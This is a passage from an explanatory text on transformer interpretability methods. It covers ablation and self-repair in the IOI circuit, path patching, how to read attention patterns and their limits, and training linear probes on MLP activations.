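Suppose heads A and B contribute *a* and *b* to a score of min(*a* + *b*, 4), with *a* = *b* = 4. The intact score is 4. Removing either head leaves it at 4, but removing both reduces it to 0. Ablating one head at a time would therefore show zero effect for each, although the entire score depends on the pair. With *a* = *b* = 3, removing either head would lower the score by only 1, while removing both would lower it by 4.

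Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller borrows an example from their literature in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if we take away one of the throws. Mueller adds that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated such exact simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Parallel components usually add to each other's effects, so ablating one of them reveals at least part of its effect.

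One remedy is to start with both heads ablated and restore A alone, which raises the score from 0 to 4. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring, in turn, misses components that only work together. If the score were min(*a*, *b*), ablating either head would bring it to 0, but restoring only one of two ablated heads would leave it at 0. Researchers don't know in advance which arrangement they face, so they need both experiments.

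### The backup heads in IOI

Redundancy explains why the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated the three *name mover heads*, which copy the correct name. They searched the ablated model again and selected the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the logits, the *backup name mover heads*. Four of them closely resemble the originals, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

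Self-repair is the general tendency of later components to make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors networks with backup components. Repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving about 30% for the ablation to detect. A head with a substitute therefore tends to show up in the results but look less important than it is.

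Some self-repair is a side effect of normalisation. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits, so if ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Ahmad and colleagues report that Rushing and Nanda, in the most systematic earlier study, attributed self-repair partly to this rescaling and partly to a few neurons in late layers, and thought a single explanation unlikely.

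Ahmad and colleagues propose a single explanation anyway. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict. They then varied the dose to these neurons in steps and measured how much various later parts of the model contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on after a failure should contribute a constant amount until the signal is weak enough, and then more. Most of the later parts followed a straight line instead:

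$$\text{contribution} = c + \gamma\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components. In 68 of them the slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative, meaning that the component's contribution rose steadily as the signal weakened. They call these 52 *counterweights*. On their account, a counterweight already responds to the signal in the intact model, and ablation only removes that signal rather than switching the component on.

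Their evidence on IOI is more limited. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The main experiments cover a single task, and the line holds only between the normal signal and its full reversal.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn self-repair into a search method. They first ablate every candidate head by itself and record how much the model's output changes. Then they ablate a known set of heads, such as the three name movers, and with those gone they ablate each candidate again. A candidate's score is the growth in its effect:

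$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid \text{known set ablated}) - E(u \mid \text{model intact})$$

*E* is the size of the change in the output, weighted towards tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. In the min(4, *a* + *b*) example, with effects measured on the score, ablating B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 4 once A is removed, so its growth is 4. An irrelevant head has a growth of 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can receive identical scores from any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model.

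On the IOI sentences, zero-ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were already contributing before the ablation, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. This fits the counterweight account better than the idea that backups are idle until needed.

The growth score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing). The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665, and ordinary one-at-a-time ablation reached 0.603. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the growth score reached 0.974 and one-at-a-time ablation 0.753. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC dropped to about 0.40, so the result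 depends on which heads are removed and not only on how much damage the removal does.

The ranking does less well at the top, where only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are on Wang and colleagues' list of backups. To test whether these eight compensate for lost name movers, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. Holding them fixed lowered the logit difference by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Adding the eight to a circuit without backups also narrowed the gap between the circuit's and the full model's responses to losing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24.

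The support is weaker beyond these documented backups. Gong and colleagues compared growth with directly measured repair in 12 further tests covering four kinds of head. Growth and repair were positively related in 11 of the tests, but their rank correlation averaged only 0.12.

The method also has to start from a known set of components, and that set will omit both members of a redundant pair if neither shows an effect when ablated alone. Searching every combination instead would mean testing 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three in GPT-2 small, and the numbers become unmanageable in larger models. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that adds one component at a time to the ablated set.

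Redundancy can also change as a model trains. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) zero-ablated two heads in Pythia-14M, a very small model with published training checkpoints, and measured how well the model's representations distinguished the meanings of ambiguous words. Early in training, ablating both heads did far more harm than ablating either one alone. By the end, ablating one of them did almost as much harm as ablating both.

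### Direct and indirect effects

Ablation measures a component's *total effect*, which combines its *direct effect* on the logits with its *indirect effect* through later components. Suppose head A directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head B reads A's output and subtracts 1.5 in response. Ablating A removes both contributions, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5 and A looks minor despite its direct effect of 2.

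Researchers can isolate the direct effect by changing the component's term in the residual stream just before the final normalisation, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does. The later components have already run, so the change can't affect them. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

A component's direct and total effects can differ widely in real models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, and compared the two effects for the 45 components with the largest direct effects. The top two had much smaller total effects. Head 18 in layer 24 had an unusually large total effect, but a researcher who looked only at direct effects would have underrated it, because most of its total effect came through later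 heads that output the letter of the correct answer.

Head B in the example corresponds to two heads in IOI (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11) that lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them *negative name mover heads* and speculate that they hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the penalty in training for confident mistakes. When the name movers are ablated, these heads lower the correct answer's logit less, which partly offsets the effect of the ablation.

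A negative effect in a sweep is a finding rather than noise. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects helps researchers avoid overlooking the negative ones. These heads still make a finished circuit hard to evaluate, because leaving them out can make the circuit score higher than it should. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

### Separating the routes with path patching

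Path patching measures one route at a time. To test whether head *h* affects a later component *R* directly, Wang and colleagues' version works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and store the output of every head.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with *h* set to its output from the other sentence. Hold all the other heads at their IOI outputs, so that the change can't travel through them, and record what *R* now receives.
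3. Run the IOI sentence once more, change only this input to *R*, and let everything after *R* respond normally. Record the change in the logit difference.

If *R* is the logits, the second run already gives the answer. In the example, path patching would give a contribution of 2 for the direct route from A and −1.5 for the route through B.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers and negative name movers this way. They then made the name movers the receivers and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence the answer by changing where the name movers attend. An ordinary ablation sweep could also flag these four heads, but it wouldn't show that they act through the name movers.

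Which routes count as direct is partly a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues block the change only at other heads and let it pass through MLP layers, so an MLP could play an important part in a route they count as direct. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that doesn't hold the other components fixed, so its score includes every route from one head to another. The paper says that a high score doesn't establish that the two heads communicate directly. Reports of path-patching results should therefore state what was held fixed.

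Even carefully separating routes doesn't show how components depend on one another. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) use the theory of causal mediation to derive what activation patching measures. They find that the indirect effect attributed to a component includes *interaction effects*, which reflect how much its influence depends on the state of other components. In the IOI circuit, components whose importance depends on others in this way either vanish from the results or look more important than they are. The remedies they consider, including adjusting the estimate and studying larger units, all fail in predictable cases. In the min(4, *a* + *b*) example, A's effect is 0 while B is working and 4 once B is gone, so a single figure for A is incomplete without the state of B.

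## What does an attention pattern show, and when does it mislead?

Researchers use ablation and path patching to find the heads that a task depends on, then usually look at a head's attention pattern to work out what it does. The pattern shows which positions the head attends to. This often suggests the right hypothesis, but the pattern doesn't show what information the head moves from those positions.

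### Queries, keys and values

At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. In GPT-2 small, each has 64 numbers. The head compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

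Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, so GPT-2 small divides by 8. According to Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, this division keeps the gradients in the softmax from vanishing. (The formula leaves out bias terms and the normalisation of the residual stream.)

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the attention pattern, while $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what the head writes. Wang and colleagues multiply the matrices in each pair and call the products the QK matrix and the OV matrix. Two heads with the same QK matrix and the same input have identical attention patterns, but their OV matrices could make one raise the logit of "Mary" and the other lower it.

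Suppose a head's scores at the final "to" of the sentence about Mary and John are 4 for "Mary", 3 for "When", 2 for the first "John", 1 for the second "John" and 0 for each of the other ten tokens. The exponentials add up to about 94.8, and "Mary" accounts for 54.6 of that, so its weight is 0.58. "When" gets 0.21 and the two "John" tokens get 0.11 between them. If the score of the first "John" rose to 4, the weight on "Mary" would fall to 0.38, even though its own score had not changed. A change in one weight may therefore come from a change in the score at any position in the row.

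### Common types of pattern

For a 14-token sentence, a head's attention pattern is a table with 14 rows and 14 columns. Each row shows where the head attends from one position, and the entries for later tokens are zero. Most rows are irrelevant to the task. If patching shows that a head matters only at the end of the sentence, only the last row is relevant. To average over many sentences, researchers group tokens by role, such as "the name that occurs once", because the same role falls at different positions in different templates.

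A few types of pattern recur in many models:

| Type | Where the head attends | In the IOI sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token just before the current one | From "went" to the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | An earlier occurrence of the current token | From the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | The token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | From the second "John" to "went" |
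| First-token | The first token of the text | From any position to "When" |

The induction pattern needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first writes at "went" that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the induction head's query matches the key at "went" because that key now contains "John". In ordinary text, the induction head copies the token it attends to, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase.

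Other heads link grammatically related words. Kadem and Zheng describe early studies that found heads connecting verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and pronouns to the nouns they refer to.

### Scoring a pattern on random tokens

An attention pattern seen on ordinary sentences usually has several possible explanations. A head that attends from the second "John" to the first may be matching identical tokens, attending to names in general, or attending to the subject of the previous clause. Running the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens removes the names and grammar and leaves only the repetition.

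Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated the sequence to make 200 tokens. They then averaged each head's weights at fixed distances:

$$\text{previous-token} = \overline{A_{i,\,i-1}}, \qquad \text{duplicate} = \overline{A_{i,\,i-100}}, \qquad \text{induction} = \overline{A_{i,\,i-99}}$$

The last two averages cover only the second half, where each token has a copy 100 positions back. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.007 on either.

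The scores supported most of the readings from IOI sentences. The circuit's two previous-token heads had the highest previous-token scores in the model. Its two main duplicate-token heads were among the top three on the duplicate score, and its two main induction heads were among the top five on the induction score.

One head in the circuit would have failed this test. On IOI sentences, head 10 in layer 0 attends from the second "John" to the first, though it also gives some weight to the tokens in between. On random tokens, it showed no such pattern. Wang and colleagues found that on ordinary web text it attends mostly to the current token, but also to an earlier occurrence if the current token is a repeated name. Random tokens include few names, so a low score on them doesn't rule out a pattern that depends on the kind of word.

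A high score also doesn't show what a head does for a task. In the IOI circuit, an induction head that copied in the usual way would raise the logit of "went" after the second "John", which wouldn't help the model choose "Mary". Later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a signal of where "John" first appeared.

### How Wang and colleagues tested their readings

The name mover heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that these heads copy that name, and tested this in two ways.

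Wang and colleagues first compared attention with output on 500 sentences. They multiplied each head's output by the vector the model uses to compute a name's logit, which measures how strongly the head writes towards that name. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81. A head that attended to names but wrote something unrelated would show no such correlation. The calculation leaves out the final normalisation, but they got similar results when they approximated it.

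The second test was the calculation, described earlier, of what each head would write if it attended fully to a name. The researchers took the residual stream at the name's position, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix. The *copy score* is the share of samples in which the name is among the top five logits, and it was above 95% for all three name movers. The test uses an early version of the residual stream, but the name movers in layers 9 and 10 receive one that many more components have written to. The copy score therefore shows that the heads can copy names, and the correlation shows that they do so on IOI sentences.

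The two negative name movers also attend to names, so someone who saw only their attention patterns could easily mistake them for ordinary name movers. But they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues showed this by reversing the sign of the heads' OV matrices, which gave a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The four heads that steer the name movers show another way to misread a pattern. At the end of the sentence, they give the second "John" an average weight of 0.51. The obvious reading is that they pass on the name "John", so that the name movers can avoid it. But they could also be passing on where "John" first appeared, which earlier heads have written into the residual stream at the second "John". To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. They measured the following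 logit differences:

| Information about the repeated name | Original position information | Inverted position information |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position information lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while switching to the other name lowers it by about 2. The heads pass on both kinds of information, but the position matters more. They pass on the position of the *first* "John", even though they attend little to that token. Inverting both kinds of information makes the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it instead of "Mary".

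The duplicate-token and induction heads also pass on a position. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences where positions were changed did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the outputs of the four steering heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. So when a duplicate-token head attends to "John", its output mainly carries the position of the earlier token, which the attention pattern doesn't show.

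Wang and colleagues say they didn't have time to check whether the QK matrices of the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens, or whether their OV matrices copy positions. They also say they don't understand why the four steering heads attend where they do.

### Large weights on small values

Each position's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by the vector $x_j W_V W_O$. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and "Mary" a weight of 0.1. At full weight, the first token's vector would add 0.1 to the logit difference and the vector for "Mary" would add 6. Their actual contributions are then 0.09 and 0.6, so "Mary" supplies 87% of the effect with a tenth of the attention. A long vector can also have no effect on the task if its direction doesn't change the logit difference.

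Many heads place much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, classified heads by the position they attend to most strongly. For 20% of the heads in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, that position was the first token. The share was 54% in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B, two open models with about a billion parameters each.

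The attention formula suggests why heads attend to the first token. The weights in each row must add up to one, even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for the spare weight because every later position can attend to it. If training makes that token's value vector small, a head that attends there outputs almost nothing.

The first position can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same in every prompt that begins with the same token. Even if the vector a head writes from that position isn't small, it carries no information about the rest of the prompt. A head that put all its attention there would write the same vector each time, and mean ablation over those prompts would change nothing.

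A head labelled as a first-token head can still attend to other positions. Xu defines *selectivity* as the attention a head gives to the target position divided by the attention it gives to a typical other position, and a head qualifies for a class when this ratio reaches 30. In Xu's 256-token sequences, an attention weight of only about 0.11 is enough. In Pythia 410M, head 14 in layer 11 has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction position. It is labelled a first-token head because the first score is larger, yet ablating it alone halved the model's accuracy on an induction task. Xu therefore advises checking every head for the pattern of interest, whatever its main label.

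The size of the ratio can also mislead. Xu's written formula divides by the weight each position would get if attention were uniform, which limits selectivity to about 255 in these sequences. But Xu reports previous-token scores of 27,776 and higher, so the code presumably divides by the attention the other positions actually received. That denominator approaches zero when a head is sharply focused, so a head with a weight of 0.9999 on its target scores about a hundred times as high as one with 0.99, although the two take nearly the same information.

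### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before circuit studies became common, language researchers often presented attention weights as explanations of a model's prediction. For instance, high attention on "waste" in a film review seemed to show that this word made the model judge the review negative. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged this practice. It mainly studied BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector called a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these hidden states, and the model uses that average to make its prediction.

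Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention should lead to different predictions. They tested the agreement by comparing attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. In a BiLSTM, the rank correlation was about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on one set of newsgroup posts. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlations on the same datasets were about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's correlations are lower because each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text, so attention to the state at "waste" isn't attention to "waste" alone.

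They tested the second expectation by shuffling the attention weights of trained models, which often barely changed the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found very different ones. In the film review, the model could attend to "was" instead of "waste" and still make the same negative prediction. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention did change the output, probably because a few words in the notes are decisive.

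Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them with weights the model might never produce, chosen separately for each text. The average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention may provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

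Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all by retraining the models with uniform attention and comparing F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On two news datasets the scores hardly changed (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934), so they excluded both. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the ordinary model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients less striking.

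Another experiment tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and combined its outputs using fixed weights from different sources. One source was a whole model that they had trained to predict like the original while attending differently, which answers their own objection to choosing weights text by text. The table gives the F1 scores:

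| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat the ones the simple network learned, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights did much worse on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, anaemia, they did just as well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the original attention for that task.

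Later work found limits to such tests. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a very different set of weights may reflect another reasonable explanation, and that nobody can tell whether it is reasonable or misleading without knowing the reasonable explanations in advance. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training alternative models didn't produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention tracks the importance of a model's intermediate representations better than the importance of the input words, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixed hidden states.

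That last problem also applies to transformers. After the first layer, the residual stream at "John" contains much more than the word "John", which is how the steering heads in IOI could attend to one position and pass on information about another. The argument from alternative weights matters less for circuit research. Even if other patterns would give the same output, the trained model still computes a particular one, and researchers can intervene to test whether the model depends on it.

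### Attention patterns and ablation effects

Several studies from 2026 compare attention patterns directly with ablation results. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* examines a transformer for tables of data. On a simple arithmetic task, heads 0 and 2 in layer 0 both concentrate their attention on few positions, with a normalised entropy of about 0.22 (0 means all the attention is on one position, and 1 means it is uniform). Ablating head 2 in layer 0 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of ablating either of the other two heads in any layer. Ablating head 0 in layer 0 had almost no effect.

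A head can therefore have concentrated attention without being necessary. The comparison is crude, though, because entropy measures how narrowly a head attends but not where. The two heads may attend to different columns of the table. The study also covers only two artificial tasks.

Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses attention patterns to choose candidate heads and then ablates them. Each test sequence contains two adjacent random tokens and later repeats the first, so the model should predict the second. Xu selected every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50, zero-ablated them together, and compared the result with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. OLMoE, the third model in the table, is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs.

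| Model | Heads selected | Intact accuracy | Selected heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In the first two models, the heads with the induction pattern mattered far more than their neighbours. In OLMoE, ablating random heads from the same layers did nearly three-quarters as much damage as ablating the selected heads, so the evidence that the selected heads are special is weaker. All the accuracies are low because the models must predict random tokens. OLMo's 1% accuracy is 20 correct answers out of 2,000.

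Using only one random set of heads as a control is another weakness, because results vary widely between sets. With a broader selection of heads in Pythia 1B, Xu's original random control raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Eight more random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%, with a mean of 8%.

An attention pattern also doesn't reliably show how much one head matters by itself. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, ablating any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points from a baseline of 16.1%, but ablating any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. In the three larger models, ablating the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads together brought induction accuracy close to zero. This fits the two-step mechanism, in which induction heads rely on previous-token heads, but several previous-token heads can supply the same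 information.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether heads that become focused on the same inputs form a circuit. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded whether each head's largest attention weight was above that head's median, then clustered heads that tended to be above their medians on the same inputs. To pass Xu's *closure test*, a group had to raise the loss and lower both the accuracy and the logit of the correct token when zero-ablated, and these effects had to stand out from those of ablating five random groups of the same size.

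The four groups of heads that Xu tested in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B passed the ablation test, one of them only weakly. In the clearest case, ablating ten heads in OLMo cut accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4%. A group of 22 heads in OLMoE failed. Xu had found this group among inputs that the model routed to its MLPs in a similar way, and the clustering there was well above chance. But ablating the group improved the model's predictions on those inputs and, even more, on the others. Heads can become focused together because they respond to the same earlier signal, even if their output isn't useful.

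Xu also ran the test on earlier training checkpoints, using each head's class from the end of training. After about a billion training tokens, Pythia's previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74, but ablating them did no damage. Xu does not establish why. The heads in later layers that would use their output may not have developed yet.

The opposite happened in OLMo. After two billion tokens, the heads that later became first-token heads had a selectivity of only 0.6, meaning they attended to the first token less than to a typical position. Yet ablating them lowered accuracy much more than ablating random heads did, but hardly changed the loss. Xu describes this as the function appearing before the pattern. The result supports only the weaker claim that these heads already did something useful, which may differ from what they did after the first-token pattern formed.

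All of Xu's ablations use zeros. This matters especially for first-token heads, because much of their output may be constant, and mean ablation would preserve that part.

### Intervening on the pattern

Ablating a head removes both its choice of positions and whatever it writes. To test the choice alone, researchers can overwrite the weights $A_{ij}$ and leave the value vectors as they are:

$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

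Researchers often replace a head's attention pattern with the uniform pattern, $\tilde{A}_{ij} = 1/i$, counting positions from one. If the score stays the same, the task doesn't depend on where the head attends, even if its pattern looks striking. If the score falls, the task does depend on it, and researchers can try other patterns to find which positions matter.

Overwriting the attention weights in a trained model tests whether that model depends on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead retrained the model for their uniform baseline, so its other parts could learn to do without attention.

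Uniform attention can itself favour one name, however. In the earlier worked example, a name mover that copies names in proportion to its attention gives "Mary" 0.58 and the two "John" tokens 0.11, so it favours "Mary". With uniform attention over 14 tokens, "Mary" gets 0.07 and the two "John" tokens get 0.14, so the head now favours "John". The logit difference falls by more than the head contributed, just as it can when resample ablation brings in the wrong name. Taking the pattern from a matching sentence with three unrelated names instead gives attention weights that the head really produces. Running both versions shows how much the result depends on the replacement.

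Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, used interventions of this kind to test a complete account of several small models. The models' task was to follow a chain of pairs, such as A to B, B to C and C to D. Three of the models had 12 layers with one head per layer, and Muşat guessed what each head did from its attention pattern. For heads that seemed to do nothing useful, Muşat replaced the pattern with uniform attention or made each position attend only to itself. For the rest, Muşat put all the weight on the one position where the head was supposed to attend.

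Replacing every pattern in this way raised the mean squared error from below 0.01, but it stayed under 0.05. The models could still do the task with attention patterns written by hand, which is much stronger evidence than a pattern that resembles a description. Muşat then removed the remaining connections one at a time to check that each was needed, and the error usually rose to between 0.17 and 0.89.

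The exception was the first useful head in each model, which attends to the previous position. Making its attention uniform left the error between 0.05 and 0.1. Muşat concludes that this head contributes little directly to the output and mainly directs later heads' attention to the right positions. Muşat had already fixed the later heads' patterns by hand, so they no longer depended on this head. The same approach can separate these two roles in larger models. If ablating a head hurts the task when later patterns are free to change, but not when researchers hold them at their original values, the head matters because it guides later attention.

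Muşat's models were small, had one head per layer and learned a single artificial task, so their attention patterns were unusually clean. In GPT-2 small, a head may spread its weight over several positions that all matter. Replacing its pattern with one that puts all the weight on a single position would then remove part of what the head does. Even a successful replacement does not show what the attended positions contain, because the value vectors still come from the model's own residual stream.

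## How are probes trained on MLP activations?

An MLP layer processes each token position separately, so it has no attention pattern to read. When ablation shows that an MLP matters for a task, researchers usually train a probe on its activations to find out what it contributes.

### Where a probe can read

With the normalisation and bias terms included, an MLP layer in GPT-2 computes

$$n = g(\hat{x} W_{in} + b_{in}), \qquad m = n W_{out} + b_{out}$$

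Here $\hat{x}$ is the normalised residual stream at one position, *n* is again the vector of MLP activations, and *m* is the MLP output. The function *g* acts on each number separately, leaving large positive values almost unchanged and moving large negative values close to zero.

Most newer models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the input number by number (⊙):

$$n = \text{SiLU}(\hat{x} W_{gate}) \odot (\hat{x} W_{up})$$

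SiLU is another smooth function of this kind. The MLP activations are still the numbers just before the final projection.

A probe can read the MLP's input, its activations or its output. In GPT-2 small these have 768, 3,072 and 768 numbers. Because the output is a linear function of the activations, a linear probe on the activations can in principle match any linear probe on the output:

$$m\,w = n\,(W_{out}\,w) + \text{constant}$$

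The layer reduces 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, which discards at least 2,304 independent directions, so a probe on the activations may pick up information that never leaves the layer. It is worth probing the output as well to see what the layer passes on.

The choice between MLP activations and MLP outputs also affects how many units a circuit needs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They used gradients to score each unit's effect on the logit difference between the singular and plural verbs, then kept the highest-scoring units and mean-ablated the rest. Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits built from the coordinates of MLP outputs. With a better scoring method,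 about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness. MLP activations also gave smaller circuits than MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

Their explanation is that the nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages meaningful features to line up with single neurons during training. The MLP output has no comparable preferred coordinates, because one could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's computation essentially unchanged.

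Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and selected 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful, including groups for Texas and naming a capital. On most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

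These results are a reason to probe the activations when the aim is to identify particular neurons. They matter less for an ordinary linear probe, which can combine all the coordinates, so no single one has to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues also selected neurons by their effect on the logits, and a probe trained to predict a label may well select different ones.

### Training the probe

For IOI, one could ask whether an MLP's activations show which of the two names is repeated, the first or the second. The steps are:

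1. Write prompts and label them. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" gets a 1 because the repeated name came first, and the version that starts "When Mary and John" gets a 0.
2. Run the model and store the activations of one MLP layer at one position, here the last "John".
3. Fit a logistic regression to the training prompts.
4. Measure its accuracy on test prompts with new names and new templates.

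Logistic regression gives each neuron a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot n_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of prompt *i*. The last term penalises large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form of probe and chooses α on a separate development set, which keeps the test prompts out of the decision.

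A probe's accuracy on its training prompts is almost no evidence that the activations encode the labeled property, because with 3,072 neurons and 2,000 prompts, a linear probe can generally fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

A random split into training and test prompts isn't enough either, because the probe may be tested on activations it was trained on. GPT-2's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that differ only in whether John gave "a drink" or "a book" have identical activations at the last "John". *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids shared words by training on one vocabulary and testing on another, then swapping the two and averaging the results. For arithmetic prompts, the training and test sets should likewise use different numbers.

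New templates guard against a different shortcut. In the sentence above, the earlier "John" is eight tokens back when it comes first and six when it comes second. A probe could classify every prompt from this template correctly from the distance alone, but it would fail on templates with other distances.

The negative examples determine what a successful probe has found. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians, which may detect names of people in general if the negative examples are random words, or anything political if they are the names of other people.

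When a property belongs to a whole passage, such as its language, researchers often average the activations over all the passage's tokens before training the probe. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this weakens the result, because averaging hides the difference between a neuron that responds to all French words and one that responds only to French nouns.

### Comparing the input with the output

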